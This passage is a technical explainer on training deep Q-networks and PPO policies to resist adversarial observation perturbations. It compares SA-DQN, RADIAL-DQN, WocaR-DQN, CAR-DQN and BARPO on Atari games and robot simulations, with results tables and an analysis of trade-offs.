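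The outer maximum makes this a hinge penalty, which stops decreasing once the network reaches a set margin $c$. Suppose $c$ is 0.1, and at the worst corrupted observation another action's Q-value exceeds that of $a_i^*$ by 0.2. The penalty is 0.2, and the update lowers the other action's value there and raises that of $a_i^*$. Once the value of $a_i^*$ is higher by at least 0.1 even at the worst observation, the penalty stays at −0.1 and no longer affects the weights.

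The weight $\kappa$ sets how much stability matters relative to accurate values. Zhang and colleagues chose it from 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. They trained without the penalty for the first 1.5 million steps, raised the budget gradually from zero to one grey level over the next 4 million, and kept it there for the last 500,000. The delay makes sense because the network's preferred actions are nearly arbitrary at the start, so there is no point in stabilizing them.

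### Searching the perturbation set or bounding it

Computing $m_i$ exactly would require finding the worst of all allowed screens, so SA-DQN approximates it in one of two ways. The PGD version searches for a harmful observation and uses the rival's lead there. The search may miss the worst observation, which would make the penalty too low.

The convex version computes an upper bound on how far each other action's Q-value can exceed the chosen action's, using linear bounds on the network's units similar to CARRL's. The resulting penalty may be too high but never too low. If all the upper bounds are negative, they prove that the action cannot change. Training with this penalty therefore directly improves the network's certificates, whereas the PGD version may produce a network that resists attacks but is hard to prove stable.

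On one graphics card, training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for the PGD version and 50 for the convex one.

| Game | PGD version, clean | PGD version, corrupted | Convex version, clean | Convex version, corrupted | Convex version, certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| BankHeist | 1245.2 | 1006.0 | 1235.4 | 1232.4 | 0.984 |
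| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 0.475 |

The attack barely lowered the convex version's scores, and extending it from 10 to 50 steps didn't lower them further. In Pong and Freeway, every action in the test episodes had a certificate, so no corruption within the budget could have changed those scores. In RoadRunner, fewer than half of the actions had one. The attacks still didn't lower the scores there, which may mean that the bounds were loose or that the attacks missed harmful corruptions.

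The PGD version had a certification rate of 0 in all four games, including Pong, where it won every point under attack.

### What SA-DQN gains and what it costs

In Freeway, an ordinary DQN scored 34.0 on clean observations and 0 under attack, while the convex version of SA-DQN scored 30.0 in both cases. If each episode is either wholly clean or wholly attacked, SA-DQN has the higher average score when more than about 12 per cent of episodes are attacked.

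In BankHeist, SA-DQN scores 1176.0 more than the standard DQN under attack (1232.4 versus 56.4) and 73.0 less on clean observations (1235.4 versus 1308.4). Its average score is therefore higher once about 6 per cent of episodes are attacked.

Which version of SA-DQN is better also depends on how common attacks are. In Freeway, the PGD version loses only 0.1 points of clean return, so it beats the convex version on average unless more than about 38 per cent of episodes are attacked. The 38 per cent figure is less reliable than the others because the PGD version has no certificates, and a stronger attack might lower its corrupted return.

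### Where stability is the wrong aim

SA-DQN's penalty trains the network to choose the same action on a corrupted observation as on the clean one, whether or not that action is right. Only the ordinary DQN loss can train the network to learn which action is best.

The penalty can also conflict with the ordinary loss. In Pong, an accurate network would give the same value to two moves that differ only in the fire button, but the penalty is lowest when one is valued at least $c$ above the other throughout the perturbation set. Since the certification rate in Pong is 1.000, the network must have given such moves different values. This does not lower the score, but the network's values no longer match $Q^*$.

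A more serious conflict arises when two true states can produce the same observation but need different actions. Suppose a robot avoiding a pedestrian should steer left in one state and right in the other. If the network values left above right at the shared observation, that lowers the penalty for the first state and raises it for the second by at least as much. Both penalties can reach their minimum only if the network prefers the same action in both states. That action could be a sharp turn that avoids the pedestrian in either state. But the penalty depends only on how stable the preferred action is, so it would be just as low for an action that causes a collision in one of them.

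### RADIAL-DQN and WocaR-DQN

Later methods keep the general approach but change the training objective. RADIAL-DQN, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses interval bound propagation to compute lower and upper bounds on each action's value within the perturbation set. It then penalises overlap between the current action's range and those of the other actions, as Li and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper. If the preferred action's value must lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and a rival's between 0.4 and 0.7, the overlap is 0.1. Once the preferred action's range lies entirely above the others, no perturbation in the set can change which action the network chooses.

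An overlap does not prove that the action can change, because the two values may never reach their extremes at the same observation. However, Li and colleagues found that RADIAL-DQN trained in about 12 hours, compared with 27 for SA-DQN on identical hardware.

WocaR-DQN (Liang et al., 2022) also estimates how much reward the policy would get under a worst-case attack and combines this estimate with the usual training target, which SA-DQN does not do. An action that looks good on clean observations can therefore lose value if it leads to a state where the policy is vulnerable to attack. WocaR-DQN took about 20 hours to train.

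### Small average errors and large rare ones

Li and colleagues argue that ordinary DQNs collapse because of errors in their learned values. Their method, CAR-DQN, therefore minimises the largest error instead of the usual average error.

The Bellman error of a Q-function at a state and action is the difference between its value there and the value the Bellman equation would assign:

$$\big|\,\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - Q(s,a)\,\big|, \qquad \mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

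It is zero everywhere only for $Q^*$. A real network always has some error left, so it matters how training adds the errors up. The $L^p$ norm raises each error to the power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $p$ grows the largest errors dominate. The limit, the $L^\infty$ norm, is simply the largest error. (Li and colleagues integrate over the states instead of averaging, which only changes the scale.)

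In their example of states on a line, the network ranks the wrong action highest on only 0.5 per cent of the line, but every state is close to one of the narrow intervals where this happens. Suppose the error is 1 inside these intervals and 0 elsewhere. The average error is then 0.005, the root mean square error ($p = 2$) is 0.07, and the largest error is 1. If the intervals were half as wide, the average error would halve and the root mean square error would also fall, but the largest error would still be 1. The network would be no more robust, because an adversary could still move the observation into one of the intervals from almost any state.

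Ordinary training data rarely include such inputs, so they contribute little or nothing to the loss. Li and colleagues prove that for any finite $p$, a Q-function can be arbitrarily close to $Q^*$ in the $L^p$ norm and still leave every state vulnerable to attack. The proof constructs a specific decision process and Q-function, so it shows that this can happen, but not that DQN training usually produces such a Q-function.

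A small largest error does give protection. Let $e$ be the largest Bellman error of $Q$. Applying $\mathcal{T}$ to two Q-functions reduces the largest difference between them by at least a factor of $\gamma$, and $\mathcal{T}Q^* = Q^*$, so

$$\lVert Q - Q^*\rVert_\infty \;\le\; \lVert Q - \mathcal{T}Q\rVert_\infty + \lVert \mathcal{T}Q - \mathcal{T}Q^*\rVert_\infty \;\le\; e + \gamma\,\lVert Q - Q^*\rVert_\infty$$

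and therefore $\lVert Q - Q^*\rVert_\infty \le e/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest Bellman error of 0.001, no Q-value is off by more than 0.1. The network can then rank a wrong action highest only where the true values of the two actions are within 0.2 of each other. In the line example, the states open to attack shrink to a strip around zero, where the best action really changes.

### From the largest error to a training loss

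The largest Bellman error over all inputs includes corrupted ones, and nobody can measure it there. The environment never starts a step from a noisy screen, so there is no reward or next state from which to compute a target. CAR-DQN uses the target of the true state instead:

$$\max_{(s,a)}\; d(s,a)\,\max_{o \in B(s)}\big|\,\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) - Q(o,a)\,\big|$$

The weight $d(s,a)$ measures how often the agent visits a state and takes an action there. The formula does not weight corrupted observations by how often they occur, so one that never occurs in training still counts fully if it lies near a state the agent visits often.

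CAR-DQN's loss trains the network to give every observation in the perturbation set the Q-values of the true state, whereas SA-DQN only keeps the order of the values stable. Matching the values is the right aim for faint pixel noise, where each noisy screen comes from only one real screen. If two true states share an observation, no network can match both targets. The best it can do is minimize the larger of the two errors, which puts each value about midway between its targets. In the earlier example of a pedestrian slightly to the left or right, these values would favour the sharp turn. The target also still takes the next state's value from a clean observation, so the loss does not account for corruption at later steps.

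Substituting the true state's target also introduces an error. Li and colleagues prove that in a smooth environment this error is at most proportional to the budget. If training reduces the substitute loss below this error, the real objective may start to rise again. They suggest this may cause instability.

CAR-DQN trains on a weighted sum of the errors in each batch, because training on only the largest error would waste the other samples. A sample with error $x$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{x/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, the weights are about 0.22, 0.22 and 0.55. A very small $\lambda$ puts all the weight on the worst sample, and a very large one gives a plain average.

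Li and colleagues compared CAR-DQN with networks trained on the $L^1$ and $L^2$ Bellman errors. Under attack, those networks scored about −21 in Pong and 0 in RoadRunner, while CAR-DQN scored 21 and 48,230. These results support the theory less strongly than the size of the gap suggests, because CAR-DQN differs from the other two in more than one way. It searches the perturbation set for the worst observation and gives more weight to the worst samples in a batch.

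A second experiment helps separate these effects. With an infinite $\lambda$, CAR-DQN still searches the perturbation set but averages over the batch. It scored 20.7 in Pong and 36,760 in RoadRunner under attack. The search therefore seems to provide most of the robustness, while the extra weight on the worst samples makes a smaller but useful contribution. Using only the worst sample reduced the return under attack in RoadRunner to 24,540.

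### Scores on the same tests

Li and colleagues compare all of these methods in their 2025 preprint. The table shows results for the convex versions, trained and attacked with a budget of one grey level. In Pong, all four robust networks scored 21.0 with and without the attack.

| Method | Freeway clean | Freeway corrupted | BankHeist clean | BankHeist corrupted | RoadRunner clean | RoadRunner corrupted |
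|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 33.9 | 0.0 | 1317.2 | 22.2 | 41,492 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1236.0 | 1232.2 | 46,372 | 44,960 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.3 | 1341.8 | 1341.8 | 46,224 | 45,990 |
| WocaR-DQN | 30.8 | 31.0 | 1315.0 | 1312.0 | 43,686 | 45,636 |
| CAR-DQN | 33.2 | 33.2 | 1349.6 | 1347.6 | 49,398 | 49,456 |

Under attack, every robust network scores far higher than the ordinary DQN, and the robust networks differ much less from one another. WocaR-DQN scored about 2,000 points higher on RoadRunner with the attack than without it, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

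CAR-DQN's lead over SA-DQN is larger when both use PGD. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN with PGD earned 49,700 on clean frames and 43,286 under attack, while SA-DQN with PGD earned 33,380 and 20,482. Li and colleagues developed CAR-DQN and ran these tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

A higher certification rate didn't mean a higher score. In RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN had 99.4 per cent of its actions certified and CAR-DQN had 76.0 per cent, yet CAR-DQN scored higher under attack at this budget. SA-DQN's rate was 81.9 per cent in these tests and 47.5 per cent in those by Zhang and colleagues, so the rate for one trained network doesn't reliably predict the rate a method will reach.

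### Does robustness have to cost clean return?

Li and colleagues argue that making a policy robust need not lower its clean return, although SA-DQN's scores in Freeway and BankHeist suggest that it does. Their reason is that the best clean policy is also the best policy under attack whenever the corruption can't change which action is best. CAR-DQN's results fit this claim. Its clean return was 0.7 lower than the ordinary DQN's in Freeway, but 32 higher in BankHeist and 7,906 higher in RoadRunner.

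Part of that improvement may come from longer training. Li and colleagues started from an ordinary DQN that had trained for 6 million steps, then trained the robust networks for another 4.5 million. A fair test of how robust training affects clean scores would give an ordinary DQN the same extra training. The network they trained on the $L^1$ error scored 43,795 in RoadRunner on clean frames, still well below CAR-DQN's score.

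Several of the same researchers later reported a much larger loss of performance in practice. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) compares ordinary PPO with PPO trained to maximise its return under the strongest attack. The last two columns give the lowest return under any of six attacks.

| Robot | Clean, ordinary | Clean, worst-case training | Lowest under attack, ordinary | Lowest under attack, worst-case training |
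|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 | 2101 | 79 | 1001 |
| Walker2d | 4662 | 2095 | 336 | 1270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 | 1412 | −213 | 1079 |
| Ant | 5381 | 1709 | −3107 | 1648 |

On HalfCheetah, worst-case training lowers reward by 3636 on clean observations and raises it by 1292 under attack. It does better on average only if more than about 74 per cent of episodes are attacked.

The paper still holds that one policy can be best both with and without an attack, but finding that policy is difficult. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps and stops where no small step helps. Against the strongest attacker, a policy that is good but fragile scores very badly, so the path from one robust policy to a better one may pass through policies that score worse than either. Training then gets stuck. In an example with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended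 at a poor solution for this reason.

The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses a less extreme attacker during training. This attacker picks the observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, regardless of how much this lowers the return. BARPO also mixes in ordinary training. Its clean return was higher than ordinary PPO's on Hopper and Walker2d, about 4 per cent lower on HalfCheetah and about 7 per cent lower on Ant. Its lowest return under attack was 1340 on Hopper and between 2699 and 3181 on the other three robots.

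The main comparison in that paper leaves out CAR-PPO, the PPO counterpart of CAR-DQN. In the earlier 2025 preprint, CAR-PPO had a higher clean return and a higher worst return than BARPO on all four robots. On Walker2d, it earned 4755 on clean observations and at least 4303 under every attack, compared with 4732 and 2699 for BARPO. But that result depends heavily on $\lambda$. With two other values, CAR-PPO's worst returns on Walker2d were 1098 and 1362.

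These results are only indirect evidence about DQNs, because the main experiments and the analysis concern methods that adjust action probabilities by gradient steps. But they show that the policy that is best in principle may be hard to reach by training against a worst case. Other PPO results suggest the opposite. On Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 inputs, SA-PPO raised the clean return from 5271 to 6624, and Zhang and colleagues found a consistent improvement over at least 15 training runs.

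Some of the disagreement disappears once the perturbation set is specified. Faint pixel noise leaves the true state identifiable, so a policy can be robust to it without performing worse on clean observations. If the perturbation can change where a pedestrian appears, the policy may have to give up some performance on clean observations to be robust. In the earlier example, the robot that swerved to be safe loses 0.2 whenever its observation is accurate, and no training method can prevent this.

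### Larger budgets than in training

A robust network may still fail when the corruption exceeds the amount it was trained for. Li and colleagues tested the networks from their comparison with budgets of three and five grey levels, although all of them had trained with one. RoadRunner shows the largest differences:

| Method | Clean | 1 grey level | 3 grey levels | 5 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
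| SA-DQN | 46,372 | 44,960 | 20,910 | 3,074 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 46,224 | 45,990 | 42,162 | 23,248 |
| WocaR-DQN | 43,686 | 45,636 | 19,386 | 6,538 |
| CAR-DQN | 49,398 | 49,456 | 28,588 | 15,592 |

CAR-DQN performs best at the trained budget, but RADIAL-DQN keeps more of its return at larger budgets, retaining about half at five grey levels. A designer unsure of the budget might therefore prefer RADIAL-DQN in this game. In BankHeist, all four networks still scored more than 1,000 at five grey levels under the PGD attack.

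Scores can drop abruptly as corruption increases. In Pong, the convex version of SA-DQN scored 21.0 under corruption of three grey levels and −19.6 under five. The PGD version already scored −19.4 at three.

Scores here also depend on the choice of attack. At five grey levels, RADIAL-DQN won every point in Pong under PGD but averaged only 4.9 under MinBest, another attack that lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action. Of the four convex versions, only WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN scored above 20 under both attacks.

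### Changes of a different kind

Even a much larger perturbation budget would not cover every corruption a camera might produce. For example, the shifted images in Korkmaz's 2023 experiments lie far outside a max-norm ball of one grey level, and a robust DQN's training loss has no term for them.

Korkmaz also tested networks trained to resist small perturbations, including SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, and found that they remained vulnerable to changes of this kind, which an attacker can make without knowing anything about the network. Ordinary training often produced a more robust policy. Robust training may therefore make a network more sensitive to some natural changes to an image. The tests covered only a few Atari games, and the cause is still unclear.

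Training with a larger max-norm budget does not solve the problem, because the perturbation set includes screens with no visible ball long before it is large enough to include a moved ball. Suppose the ball in Pong is 150 grey levels brighter than the background. With a budget of 75, an adversary can darken the ball and brighten the background until both are the same grey, and no policy can play well from that frame alone.

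Attacks built with diffusion models exploit this gap. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that generates realistic screens that misrepresent the true situation but are consistent with the preceding frames. The attack seriously harmed the performance of agents with existing defences, including agents that withstand large pixel budgets. Most of this harm is probably wrong-state error, and a denoiser is unlikely to change a screen that looks normal.

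A designer who expects such changes could include them in the perturbation set. The penalty in SA-DQN works with any set $B(s)$, so for Pong the set could contain all screens with the ball a few pixels lower. But the best paddle movement often depends on the ball's true position, so keeping the action the same across the set would be a mistake in many states. The agent would do better with a compromise like the one CARRL makes.
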